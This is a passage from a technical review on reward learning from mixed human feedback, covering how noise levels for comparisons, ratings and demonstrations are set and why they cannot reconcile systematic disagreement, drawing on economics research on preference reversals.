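Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated the noise of ratings relative to comparisons by fitting both jointly to human data. More recent work on mixed feedback often takes the noise levels as given. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the reward-rational formula for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, with β given as a parameter of the set-up.

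### Why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it

Ghosal and colleagues measured what a good estimate of β is worth, first in simulation. An agent moved across a ten-by-ten grid, and its reward depended on the colours of the tiles it visited. For each mode, the researchers picked four random calibration rewards, asked the simulated person five questions about each, and estimated β from the answers. They then asked five questions about a new reward and inferred it under three conditions:

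- fitted: the β estimated in calibration;
- default: β = 1;
- oracle: the true β.

Each condition's score is its regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. A regret of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent did no better than moving at random.

When the simulated person made many errors, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of β = 1 and came close to the oracle. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, the default did about as well as the others. Assuming too much rationality therefore increased regret much more than assuming too little.

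The reason is that a single mistake counts much more heavily against the true reward when the assumed β is high. Suppose A's true reward is 2 higher than B's and the person picks B by accident. Under the true reward, this answer has a probability of 12% if β is assumed to be 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if β is assumed to be 5. Under a rival reward that makes A and B equally good, either answer has a probability of one half. At β = 1, three correct answers make up for the mistake. At β = 5, it takes fourteen, because the mistake divides the odds in favour of the true reward by about 11,000 and each correct answer at most doubles them.

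Ghosal and colleagues prove in general that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β grows. They also argue that the robot's belief concentrates on fewer rewards as the assumed β rises, so the robot becomes more confident whether or not it is right.

Their first proposition covers the opposite mistake, underestimating β. They claim this does no damage if people never err, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. This claim is too strong. If someone picks A over B, a reward gap of 2 makes that choice more probable than a gap of 1 does, so a true gap of 1 doesn't maximise the likelihood. But the true reward always gives a correct comparison a probability of at least one half, so no correct answer can count heavily against it. That is enough to explain why a low β is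 the safer mistake in their experiments.

Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side when setting β may not carry over to a joint model of choices and ratings. In their results, when the default β was too low, the inferred colour values were less accurate, even though the agent's behaviour hardly suffered. That inaccuracy matters more in a joint model, because ratings are direct evidence about those values. Suppose the true β is 3 per rating point and A is one point better than B, so people pick A 95% of the time. A model that assumes β = 1 needs a gap of 3 to explain these choices, but the ratings show a gap of 1, so the choices and ratings appear to conflict when they are actually consistent.

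### When the errors are systematic

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three biases. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards. A person with an extremal bias attends to the most intense moments and neglects the rest. An optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimates it. Each simulated person chose with β = 1 according to these distorted values, so no β correctly relates their choices to the true reward. The oracle in this experiment knew the exact form of the bias.

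For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret under myopia and the extremal bias but not under optimism, and regret often remained far above the oracle's. In a test that combined myopia with the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting also helped substantially for myopic comparisons, though over a narrower range of the bias, and made little difference for myopic stops.

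Part of this gain comes from giving a biased person's demonstrations less weight. When the researchers lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, its performance came closer to that of the fitted β, and when they raised it to 5, the gap widened. A lower β reduces the weight on the person's demonstrations, but it doesn't indicate which way the person errs.

The researchers then asked when fitting β works. Under myopia, the estimated β was similar whatever reward the person pursued, so a value from calibration could be reused for a new reward. Under optimism, the estimate varied more. Even a stable β and a good fit do not guarantee the right reward. Under extreme myopia, the estimate was stable and the noisy-rational model matched the behaviour closely, but the fitted condition did worse than the oracle because almost every candidate reward explained the behaviour equally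 well.

Calibration data contain more information than Ghosal and colleagues used. For comparisons and stops, they reduce a person's answers to one number, β, chosen so that the total reward expected under the model equals the total reward of the options the person chose. A person who errs at random and one who always overlooks blue tiles therefore get the same β if they earn the same total on the same questions. But the developer knows the right answer to every calibration question and could see that the second person's errors all involve blue. The same answers could be used to test for bias or estimate its size.

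Biases can also affect one mode but not another. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges how a robot will respond to the controls gives poor demonstrations, but that person can still easily compare two finished movements. A separate β for each mode would rightly shift weight towards the comparisons here, even though the errors in the demonstrations aren't random.

### Which question to ask, and whom

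Noise levels matter even more when the robot chooses its own questions. Ghosal and colleagues let it pick whichever question it expected to give the most information about the reward. At high β, demonstrations were more informative, since a person who demonstrates a task chooses from all possible behaviours. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both modes. An erratic demonstrator mostly ends up with one of the many behaviours that reveal little about the reward, whereas the robot can build a comparison from two behaviours that reveal a lot.

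In the next simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The researchers gave the robot either the true values or β = 1 for all three, and varied this separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. The true values mattered most for choosing questions, because a robot that assumes β = 1 throughout can't identify comparisons as its best source. The researchers then changed the true values to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and the assumed value to 10 for all three. The robot still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the right choice, but gave them far too much weight, so the true values mattered more for interpreting answers.

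Seven people, aged 21 to 58, gave real feedback in a study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five stated rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the interface at six steps per second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed no key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour. To infer each reward, the researchers used a β estimated from the feedback on the other four. Compared with β = 1, the fitted β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for active questioning (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

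The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values overstate the evidence if the test treated the trials as independent. The participants also pursued stated rewards throughout, so the study shows that β carries over from one stated reward to another, but not whether it carries over to people's own preferences. The experiments are good evidence that noise differs between modes and that the difference matters, but none of them included ratings, so they support the same conclusion about σ only by analogy.

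The same reasoning applies to people who differ in reliability. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that, when each person's β is known, the most rational person is often not the best one to ask. The frequency of a person's errors indicates the size of the gap between two items, so the choices of someone who never errs show which item is better but not by how much. By the information formula for comparisons, β²p(1 − p), the ideal person to ask has a β of about 2.4 when the gap is 1 and about 0.6 when the gap is 4.

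Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Over 100 questions, asking the teacher with the greatest expected benefit worked better than asking a random teacher, always asking the most rational one, or always asking one with β = 1. The method mostly chose reliable teachers early on, while it was still unclear which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later. But it needs the right β for each teacher, and they leave learning those values to future work.

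### Combining modes with and without their noise levels

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did include ratings. They simulated six modes of feedback on short segments of behaviour, mostly from simulated robots:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons;
- demonstrations;
- corrections of an imperfect attempt;
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions;
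- comparisons between two such descriptions.

Metz and colleagues controlled the noise for all six feedback types with one parameter. They call it β, but here a larger value means more noise. For ratings, they added a normally distributed error, cut off at the ends of the scale. For comparisons, they added the error to the underlying rewards and then recomputed which segment was better, so mistakes occurred mostly between segments of similar quality. At the same noise setting, the learned reward's correlation with the true one dropped more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. So a shared noise setting can't replace a separate noise level for each feedback type, even in a simulation built to treat them alike.

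Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the six modes and combined them, either by a simple average or by giving more weight to the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the combination matched the best single mode. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single mode, and sometimes worse. A model's certainty was measured by how closely several versions of it agreed. This doesn't measure how reliable the human answers are, since a model can become very certain about thousands of ratings that share the same error.

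*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward jointly to simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, each with its own probability formula, instead of averaging separately trained rewards. For ratings, the method learns the boundaries between grades, but the size of the random error is fixed. The noise parameters for the other modes are also inputs. Baur and colleagues mention that the method could infer them, but the main experiments used the values that had generated the data. On a scale where 100 matches training on the true reward, the joint model scored between 93.5 and 100 on four tasks. Averaging separate reward models gave 94.1 on one of the tasks and between 47 and 60 on the other three. The advantage of combining modes is less clear when the total number of answers is the same, since one informative mode often beat a mixture on the grid tasks.

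Baur and colleagues also made the simulated answers noisier, or the stops differently timed, than the model assumed. These are the scores on one of the grid tasks:

| Mode with the wrong noise parameter | That mode alone: right → wrong | All four modes: right → wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Ratings | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Emergency stops | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |

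The averages cover ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points. Other types of feedback largely made up for a wrong noise level in comparisons, ratings or stops, but not in demonstrations. This may be because the model assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations and so treated them as the most reliable. All the feedback came from one simulated reward, and Baur and colleagues leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

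Others have given up the idea that a whole mode has one noise level. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the formula is

β = s(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets β ≈ 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets β ≈ 0.02, so the suspect answer has almost no effect on the reward.

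Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They report that a language model trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained without it. A single positive β for all the comparisons could not have achieved this, because with three biased labels for every correct one, the learned reward would favour the biased answer. The improvement comes from outside information about which answers to distrust. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using validation data with known answers, and they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse the language model's judgments that pointed the wrong way. Used this way, β expresses how far the developer believes a particular answer rather than how erratic people are.

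## How do economists explain disagreement between choices and prices as error?

The joint models above assume one reward and a separate amount of error for each type of feedback. Economists have tested the same idea on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. If errors alone can produce these reversals, choices and prices need not reflect different preferences. In a classic reversal, someone chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher, and in an opposite reversal, someone chooses the long shot but prices the safe bet higher.

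### One preference and two error rates

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed the simplest model of this kind in 1971, in the paper that reported the reversals, and rejected it. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, sets it out in full. It has three parameters:

- p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet;
- r is the probability that a person chooses the bet they like less;
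- s is the probability that a person's two prices rank the bets in the wrong order.

If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of each combination of answers depends on which bet the person truly prefers:

| Answers | If the person prefers the safe bet | If the person prefers the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet chosen and priced higher | (1 − r)(1 − s) | rs |
| Classic reversal | (1 − r)s | r(1 − s) |
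| Opposite reversal | r(1 − s) | (1 − r)s |
| Long shot chosen and priced higher | rs | (1 − r)(1 − s) |

The predicted frequency of each row is p times the first chance plus (1 − p) times the second. A classic reversal happens when someone who prefers the safe bet chooses correctly and prices wrongly, or when someone who prefers the long shot chooses wrongly and prices correctly, so its predicted frequency is p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s). With p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the model predicts 21% classic reversals and 13% opposite ones.

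The rate of classic reversals minus the rate of opposite reversals is (2p − 1)(s − r). One kind is therefore more common than the other only if people's true preferences are unevenly split and the two error rates differ. Classic reversals are more common if most people prefer the safe bet and pricing is noisier than choosing, or if most people prefer the long shot and choosing is noisier.

Under the first of these explanations, errors can push the share of people who favour the safe bet towards 50% but not past it, because an error rate of one half amounts to answering at random. If most people truly prefer the safe bet, most should therefore also price it higher. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 144 of 184 people chose the safe bet more often than not, but 156 put a higher median price on the long shot. One value of p cannot produce both majorities if error rates are at most one half.

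Lichtenstein and Slovic had the same problem with their own data. Solving the equations for p gave values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.315 in their three samples, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so they used p = 0.5, which gives that maximum. At p = 0.5 the model predicts equal numbers of classic and opposite reversals whatever r and s are, and a statistical test rejected this prediction in all three samples.

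Braga objects that they had tested only p = 0.5. He fitted all three parameters, limiting r to at most one half. In the largest sample, the best fit was p = 0.12, r = 0.46 and s = 0. These values imply that few students preferred the safe bet, that their prices always put the bets in the right order, and that they chose almost at random. With these values the model produces lopsided reversals, about 40% classic and 6% opposite. The fit was still so poor that Braga rejected the model in every sample, although his test leaned in the model's favour. The test treats a student's answers to several pairs as independent, which overstates the evidence somewhat.

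Fitting separate noise levels to conflicting data can mislead, as this case shows. The model could fit the conflict only by treating one mode as free of error and the other as almost uninformative, though nothing in the data showed that students chose at random.

Braga also doubts that a single error rate s makes sense for prices. Suppose an inattentive person names any amount between zero and the bet's prize with equal probability. Given a safe bet that pays £8 and a long shot that pays £32, this person will price the long shot higher 87.5% of the time. The error rate is therefore 87.5% for someone who prefers the safe bet but 12.5% for someone who prefers the long shot. Braga considers random prices unrealistic, since most mistakes are probably smaller and more symmetric, but the example shows how careless pricing can favour the long shot because its larger prize allows higher prices.

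### Repeating the questions in separate sessions

When people answer each question only once, it is hard to tell whether errors come from choosing or pricing. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, therefore questioned people in five sessions. They made choices in three sessions and stated selling and buying prices in the other two. If someone picks the safe bet in one session and the long shot in another, and their taste hasn't changed, at least one of those choices was an error. If they pick the safe bet every time and still price the long shot higher, the error is more plausibly in the price.

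Schmidt and Hey fitted an extended error model to these answers. In their fit, pricing errors accounted for a considerable fraction of the reversals and choice errors for few, the opposite of Braga's fit to the 1971 data. Scale compatibility is the idea that people give extra weight to an attribute measured in the same unit as their answer, such as the prize money when they state a price. Schmidt and Hey concluded that it cannot be the main explanation on its own.

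Their finding supports giving prices a higher noise level than choices, but it doesn't establish that the pricing errors are random. A person who overprices every long shot by £10 makes a pricing error each time, and attributing the error to the price doesn't distinguish this habit from an occasional slip.

### Errors that never choose the obviously worse bet

In 2009 the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy proposed a model that derives the errors in prices from the errors in choices. It reflects the observations that people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, but that people seldom pick a bet that is plainly worse, or dominated. One bet is dominated by another if it never offers a better chance of winning at least a given amount.

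To compare A and B, the model uses a third bet F, the best bet that neither A nor B is worse than. For a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 20% chance of £48, F is a 20% chance of £12. The probability of choosing A then depends on how much A and B each add to F:

P(A chosen over B) = φ(u(A) − u(F)) / [φ(u(A) − u(F)) + φ(u(B) − u(F))],

where u is the utility of a bet and φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0. If A dominates B, then F is B itself, so B adds nothing and nobody ever chooses it.

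The model uses the same formula for prices as for choices. It treats a person pricing a bet as if they compared it with every possible sum of money. The probability that they state a price of at most £10, for example, equals the probability that they would take £10 instead of the bet. The stated price is one random draw from the resulting distribution, and it can never exceed the bet's prize.

Suppose a person values bets at their average payoff and φ(x) = x. The safe bet and the long shot are both worth £9.60, so the person chooses each half the time, and the median price of each is also £9.60. But the price of the safe bet cannot go above £12, while the price of the long shot does so 43% of the time. The person prices the long shot higher than the safe bet 55% of the time. This person makes classic reversals 27% of the time and opposite ones 23% of the time, despite being indifferent and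 having no bias in choosing.

The two kinds of reversal differ only mildly in frequency here. If the long shot pays £36 instead, the person chooses the safe bet 60% of the time and still prices the long shot higher 46% of the time. The classic reversals then rise to 28% and the opposite ones fall to 21%. Neither case comes near the ratios that experiments usually find.

### When people answer with a probability instead of a price

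Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested whether Blavatskyy's model could explain reversals once people no longer had to answer in money. Sixty people each made 90 decisions, and the experimenters paid out one of those decisions at random.

In the traditional task, a person owns a bet and names the lowest price at which they would sell it. The computer draws a random offer, and the person sells at that offer if it is at least the price they named. Naming a false price can only make them miss a good sale or accept a bad one, so they do best to name their true price. In the reversed task, the person starts with cash and names the lowest probability of winning a given prize for which they would give up the cash. In two further tasks, people name probabilities that make one bet as good as another, with an $80 prize as the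 common standard of comparison.

Collins and James compared these answers with direct choices between the bets, which they displayed as pie charts. They also fitted Blavatskyy's model to each person's choices, prices and probabilities together. For each task, the table gives the share of comparisons that were reversals, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| What people stated | Classic reversals | Opposite reversals |
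|---|---|---|
| A price for a bet | 45% (21%) | 3% (20%) |
| A chance of the bet's prize that is as good as some cash | 17% (23%) | 10% (10%) |
| A chance of $80 that is as good as a bet | 16% (16%) | 16% (16%) |
| A chance of the bet's prize that is as good as a chance of $80 | 8% (5%) | 33% (37%) |

Prices led to reversals in 48% of comparisons, against 27% for probabilities matched to cash. A third of the participants had at most one reversal out of five with prices, compared with 65% with probabilities. Collins and James conclude that stating a price when the choice is between pie charts causes many of the reversals, and that random variation in people's answers accounts for the rest.

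For prices, the table shows that the fitted model predicted about as many opposite reversals as classic ones, but there were actually about 17 classic ones for each opposite one. The first cause has to account for this asymmetry, which the model was meant to explain. Collins and James add the response mode from outside the model, so their account of the traditional experiment doesn't explain it by error alone.

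The model also fits the third task well partly because the results are averaged across pairs. For the pair with the smallest prizes, 17% of comparisons were classic reversals and 5% were opposite ones. For the pair with the largest prizes, 7% were classic and 35% were opposite, while the model predicted only 15% opposite. Probabilities did not always reduce reversals by much. In the last row, reversals made up about 40% of comparisons, compared with 48% with prices.

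Fewer reversals did not mean more sensible answers. Collins and James gave people two checks that asked them to value a certain $12, which has only one right answer. Not counting errors of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of participants got both checks wrong when they answered with a probability, compared with 17% when they answered with a price. Probability answers may agree better with choices because the two tasks lead people into similar mistakes.

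The model also assigns zero probability to some mistakes that people make. For example, four of the 60 participants chose a 25% chance of $40 over a 70% chance of $42. A single such answer would make the likelihood zero, so Collins and James left these answers out of the fit. Reward models that allow for an occasional random answer avoid this problem.

### Which parameters carry over from one task to another

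Collins and James then fitted the model to each person's prices, probabilities and choices separately. The fit estimates each person's degree of risk aversion, which is part of their preferences, and a noise parameter α, the exponent in φ(x) = x^α, which works much like β.

People who were cautious in one task did not tend to be cautious in the others, which is evidence against a single set of preferences behind all three. The rank correlation of risk aversion was −0.16 between prices and probabilities, −0.03 between prices and choices, and −0.06 between probabilities and choices, none distinguishable from zero. People who were erratic in one task did tend to be erratic in the others, with correlations between the noise parameters of 0.64, 0.38 and 0.35.

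In these data, preferences differed between tasks while people's relative noisiness was consistent across them, which is nearly the reverse of what a joint reward model assumes. With 60 participants and noisy individual estimates, a modest true correlation in risk aversion could have gone undetected. But the typical level of risk aversion also differed between the tasks, which noisy individual estimates would not easily explain.

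Collins and James think the result supports their view that each task turns the same random variation into its own pattern of answers. For example, noise could mostly push prices of long shots up and choices towards safe bets. However, the number of reversals in the pricing task was uncorrelated with the number of dominance errors (correlations of −0.02 and 0.00 for two kinds of error), whereas one might expect the most error-prone people to reverse most often if noise worked this way.

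### Regular answers within a task, different answers between tasks

Loomes and Pogrebna agree that random variation can make reversals look more systematic than they are, so they repeated their questions. They inferred how much each person valued the two bets from that person's choices between bets and sums of money. When they ranked the bets by these values, only 13 of 184 people showed a reversal, 12 classic and one opposite, whereas direct valuations had produced 117 classic reversals. An earlier experiment with 101 people and a different pair of bets, which used only choices, had given 9 classic reversals and one opposite. For bets like these, choices are largely consistent with one another, and the conflict arises when people have to state a number.

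The valuations were also consistent with one another. People who gave high values to one long shot also gave high values to another (a rank correlation of 0.915), and the same held for two safe bets (0.846). But a person's direct valuation of a long shot was only weakly correlated with the value implied by their choices (0.165), and the correlation for the safe bet was not much stronger (0.308). How much more a person valued the long shot than the safe bet was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding difference implied by their choices (0.005).

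Random error weakens correlations, but it is unlikely to explain a drop this large. If the two methods measured exactly the same preferences and the valuations were as reliable as the 0.915 suggests, then by the usual correction for measurement error, about 97% of the variation in the choice-based values would have to be noise to bring the correlation down to 0.165. Those values were based on 32 choices per bet, and people responded sensibly to the sums on offer, taking the long shot 71% of the time against £4 and 15% against £11.

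Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that valuing a bet and choosing between bets involve different mental processes, each regular in its own way. They tried to keep the tasks alike by mixing the valuations in with the choices, never mentioning buying or selling, and starting the slider at zero for every bet. They admit that they have no model of the valuation process. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people start from the prize and adjust down too little. That would fit the overpricing of long shots, but someone who adjusts too little for one kind of bet should also do so for the other, and the correlation between people's valuations of long shots and of safe bets was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

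Blavatskyy's model does not fit these data well. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that, for some bets, it allows people to choose the safe bet but price the long shot above the safe bet's prize. However, his assumptions do not allow this for the bets they used. In his model, a person who usually chooses the safe bet must truly prefer it, so their median price for the long shot must be below £12, the most the safe bet can pay. The 85 people who chose the safe bet every time but valued the long shot at more than £12 contradict this.

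Collins and James can answer part of this. Their own model also failed for prices, and Loomes and Pogrebna asked for valuations only in money, so Loomes and Pogrebna's results don't contradict the finding that probability answers agree better with choices. Noise that a task pushes mostly in one direction would also remain in the median of repeated answers, though such an error is no longer noise in the sense of β and σ.

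### Delayed payments and conflicts among choices themselves

*Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) extended the test to delayed payments. Participants compared hypothetical payments of £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years, and stated what each was worth in cash today. Li and Loomes asked every question four times, scattered among other tasks.

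More than half of the 116 people who completed the study sometimes chose a future payment and sometimes chose the cash instead, for at least three of the eleven cash sums offered. Reversals persisted despite this inconsistency. Among the 102 people whose answers allowed the comparison, 47 mostly chose the earlier payment but gave the later one a higher median value, and one did the opposite.

Unlike in the study of bets, the conflict remained when Li and Loomes worked out the values from repeated choices between each payment and cash. The count was then 38 to 2, and it was still 29 to 1 when they treated differences of £25 or less as ties. So people chose the earlier payment over the later one, although their other choices implied that the later one was worth more. No β can reconcile these answers, because they all come from comparisons.

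An influential earlier study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) attributed only about 15% of reversals with delayed payments to inconsistent choices, and most of the rest to overpricing of the later payment. Li and Loomes reply that this diagnosis used only the 104 of 296 reversals where a sum fixed in advance happened to lie between a person's two stated values, and that it could not detect overpricing of the earlier payment. In their own data, people stated higher values than their choices implied for both payments, by £366 on average for the earlier one and £608 for the later.

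These results give some support for a link between uncertainty and bias. When people chose, they also said whether they "definitely" or only "probably" preferred an option. When people valued the options directly, nearly all the "probably" preferences for cash seemed to turn into preferences for the future payment. An unsure person may be more easily swayed by how a question is asked, in which case noise and bias would grow together.

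It is also unclear whether the choices or the direct valuations are wrong. Choices are the usual benchmark, but Li and Loomes's choice-based values imply that people discount the later payment by about 23% a year and the earlier one by 49%. The direct valuations imply 11% and 18%, which are closer to ordinary interest rates. Li and Loomes suggest that people may undervalue future money when they choose. If so, an error model that treats choices as correct would adjust the valuations when it should adjust the choices.

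### From prices to ratings

Prices and ratings both attach a number to one item at a time, but several of the mechanisms above depend on features that ratings lack. First, a price is in the same unit as a bet's prize, money, which may draw attention to the prize. A grade from 1 to 10 for a chatbot's answer shares no unit with anything in the answer. The lack of a shared unit may be why ratings of a bet's attractiveness, in Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work, depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did.

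Prices and ratings also differ in their range of possible answers. A sensible price can go as high as the prize, so a long shot leaves more room for overpricing than a safe bet. In Blavatskyy's model, this makes reversals go one way more often than the other. A rating scale has the same top and bottom for every item, so careless answers don't favour one item like this. They pull all grades towards the middle and shrink the gaps between items. If raters are equally careless about each item, the average order stays the same. If they find one excellent answer harder to judge than another, its grade may move further towards the middle, and the order could change.

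The closest economic counterpart to a rating is a probability answer, which also has fixed ends. Collins and James found fewer reversals with probability answers than with prices, but with the largest prizes, reversals were five times as common in the opposite direction as in the direction seen with prices. A bounded scale therefore does not guarantee that disagreement with choices is symmetric.

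Economists often pay people according to the prices they state, so that answering honestly is in their interest. This is hard to do for ratings because nobody knows the right grade for an answer. Raters usually earn the same whatever they type. Weak incentives could well make ratings noisier, but they are less likely to cause systematic disagreement, since valuations and choices conflicted strongly both when people were paid for their answers (Loomes and Pogrebna) and when they were not (Li and Loomes).

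## Can separate noise levels account for a systematic disagreement?

Random error can make one kind of reversal more common than the other, but it could not explain the most consistent reversals in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment. Noise in joint reward models has a similar limit, which is easy to prove because most of these models assume the noise is symmetric and equally large for every item.

### What symmetric noise can produce

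Let d be A's reward minus B's. A person chooses A with probability s(βd). For any β above 0, this is more than one half if d is positive and less than one half if d is negative. With enough comparisons, most choices will therefore favor the item with the higher reward.

A rating of A is u_A + b plus a random error. If the error is symmetric around zero, the median rating of A is u_A + b and the median rating of B is u_B + b, so the medians differ by d. The sign of d therefore determines both the majority choice and the order of the median ratings. β affects only the size of the majority, and σ only the scatter of the ratings, so no values of β and σ can make the majority choice and the median ratings disagree.

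The argument works for any rule under which people pick the better item more than half the time, not just the logistic formula. Occasional random answers, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, bring every probability closer to one half without crossing it. The argument also allows β to vary between people and questions, as in the work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. It still holds when rating errors are skewed, if the skew is the same for every item, because it then shifts all the medians equally.

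Separate noise levels can explain contradictions between individual answers, but not a reversal that persists in large samples. With β = σ = 1 and d = 0.5, a person chooses B 38% of the time, and if they rate each item once, B gets the higher rating 36% of the time. If the errors are independent, one choice and one pair of ratings contradict each other about 47% of the time. With 100 comparisons and 100 ratings of each item, the chance that the majority choice contradicts the average ratings is below 1%, and it keeps falling as the data grow.

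The proof also assumes that everyone who answers has the same reward. Suppose one rater gives A a 3 and B a 2, another gives A a 9 and B an 8, and a third gives A a 1 and B a 7. If each rater chooses the option they rated higher, two of the three choose A, but the median rating is 3 for A and 7 for B. A conflict between choices and ratings in pooled data can therefore come from differences in taste. Loomes and Pogrebna's counts avoid this problem because they compare each person's majority choice with the same person's median valuation.

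### One pair of items in conflict

A joint model still has to assign rewards when choices and ratings conflict. Suppose they agree on many other items, which have fixed β = 1 and σ = 1. For A and B, 70 of 100 comparisons favour A, but B's average rating is 0.5 higher, based on 100 ratings of each item. The choices alone imply that A's reward is higher by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, while the ratings alone imply that B's is higher by 0.5.

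The best joint value of d is the one where the pulls of the two modes cancel. The comparisons pull with a force of 70 − 100 s(d), the number of choices of A minus the number the model predicts. The difference between the average ratings has a variance of 2σ²/100 = 0.02, so the ratings pull with a force of (−0.5 − d)/0.02 = −25 − 50d. Adding the two gives

45 − 100 s(d) − 50d = 0,

and the solution is d ≈ −0.07. With this gap, the model predicts that people choose A 48% of the time and rate B 0.07 higher. Neither prediction is close to what people did.

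The result also depends heavily on the assumed noise:

| Data and assumed noise | Best gap d | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | −0.50 | 38% |
| Both, β = 1, σ = 0.5 | −0.36 | 41% |
| Both, β = 1, σ = 1 | −0.07 | 48% |
| Both, β = 2, σ = 1 | +0.10 | 55% |
| Both, β = 1, σ = 2 | +0.37 | 59% |
| Choices alone, β = 1 | +0.85 | 70% |

With these data, A ranks higher whenever βσ² is greater than 1.25. At β = 1, the ranking switches at σ ≈ 1.12, so a developer who estimates σ at 1.10 and another who estimates it at 1.15 would train their systems to prefer different items. Estimates of the noise ratio are rarely that precise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fitted values that differed by more than a factor of two between tasks.

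For a single pair of items, the noise levels β and σ can change which item ranks higher only when choices and ratings conflict. If both favour A, no noise levels can put B ahead, because both push the estimated reward gap in the same direction. If they conflict, the noise levels determine which mode the estimate follows, even though they describe only how much each mode's answers scatter.

Collecting more data doesn't resolve the conflict. With 100 times as many answers in the same proportions, the estimate of d is still −0.07, but its standard error falls from about 0.12 to about 0.01. The fitted model would then imply with high confidence that B is slightly better than A, a conclusion that neither mode supports. A statistical test can reveal the conflict, but the fitted gap and its standard error don't show it.

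Pukdee and colleagues prove what Bradley-Terry training recovers from comparisons that no set of scores can fit. The training loss is a constant plus the average difference between people's choice probabilities and the model's, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the learned scores depend partly on which pairs the developer collected.

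The joint likelihood makes the same kind of compromise between modes. If the developer collects 400 comparisons of A and B instead of 100, and 280 favour A, the best-fitting gap moves from −0.07 to +0.37, exactly as if σ had doubled. The winner changes from B to A because the developer collected more comparisons, even though people's preferences and the reliability of their answers stayed the same.

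### False confidence from a shared bias

A bias that affects all ratings of an item equally doesn't increase their scatter, so σ stays the same and a developer can't use it to detect the bias. For example, if raters grade every confident-sounding answer half a point too high, their grades for one such answer may still agree closely.

Suppose all ratings of an item share the same bias, and this bias varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.5. With rating noise σ = 1, the average of 100 ratings has a reported standard error of 0.1. The true error includes both the noise and the bias, so it is √(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true reward only about 30% of the time. With 10,000 ratings, the reported error falls to 0.01 but the true error stays at about 0.5, so the interval contains the true reward about 3% of the time.

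Even an unlimited number of these ratings is no more informative than four unbiased ones, since four ratings with σ = 1 also give an error of 0.5. The model nevertheless counts every rating in full when it combines them with the comparisons. With 100 ratings of each item, it assigns the ratings an information of 50 about the gap between A and B, twice the 25 that 100 comparisons give at a tie. The correct figure is about 1.9, so if the comparisons are unbiased, the ratings should have about one thirteenth of the comparisons' weight.

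Raising σ cannot fix this. A σ of 5.1 would give the right error for 100 ratings, but it would imply that the ratings scatter five times as widely as they do. It would also give the wrong error for any other number of ratings. With 400, it implies an error of about 0.26, while the true error is still about 0.5.

Comparisons can also share a bias. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers whatever its quality, even 10,000 comparisons will not average out the error. Because people agree about which answer to pick, the fitted β will be high and the comparisons will look reliable.

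### Noise that differs between items

The proof fails if the size or shape of the noise depends on the item, because noise alone can then produce a systematic disagreement. For example, Blavatskyy restricts errors so that a price cannot exceed the prize. A rating scale with a maximum can have a similar effect.

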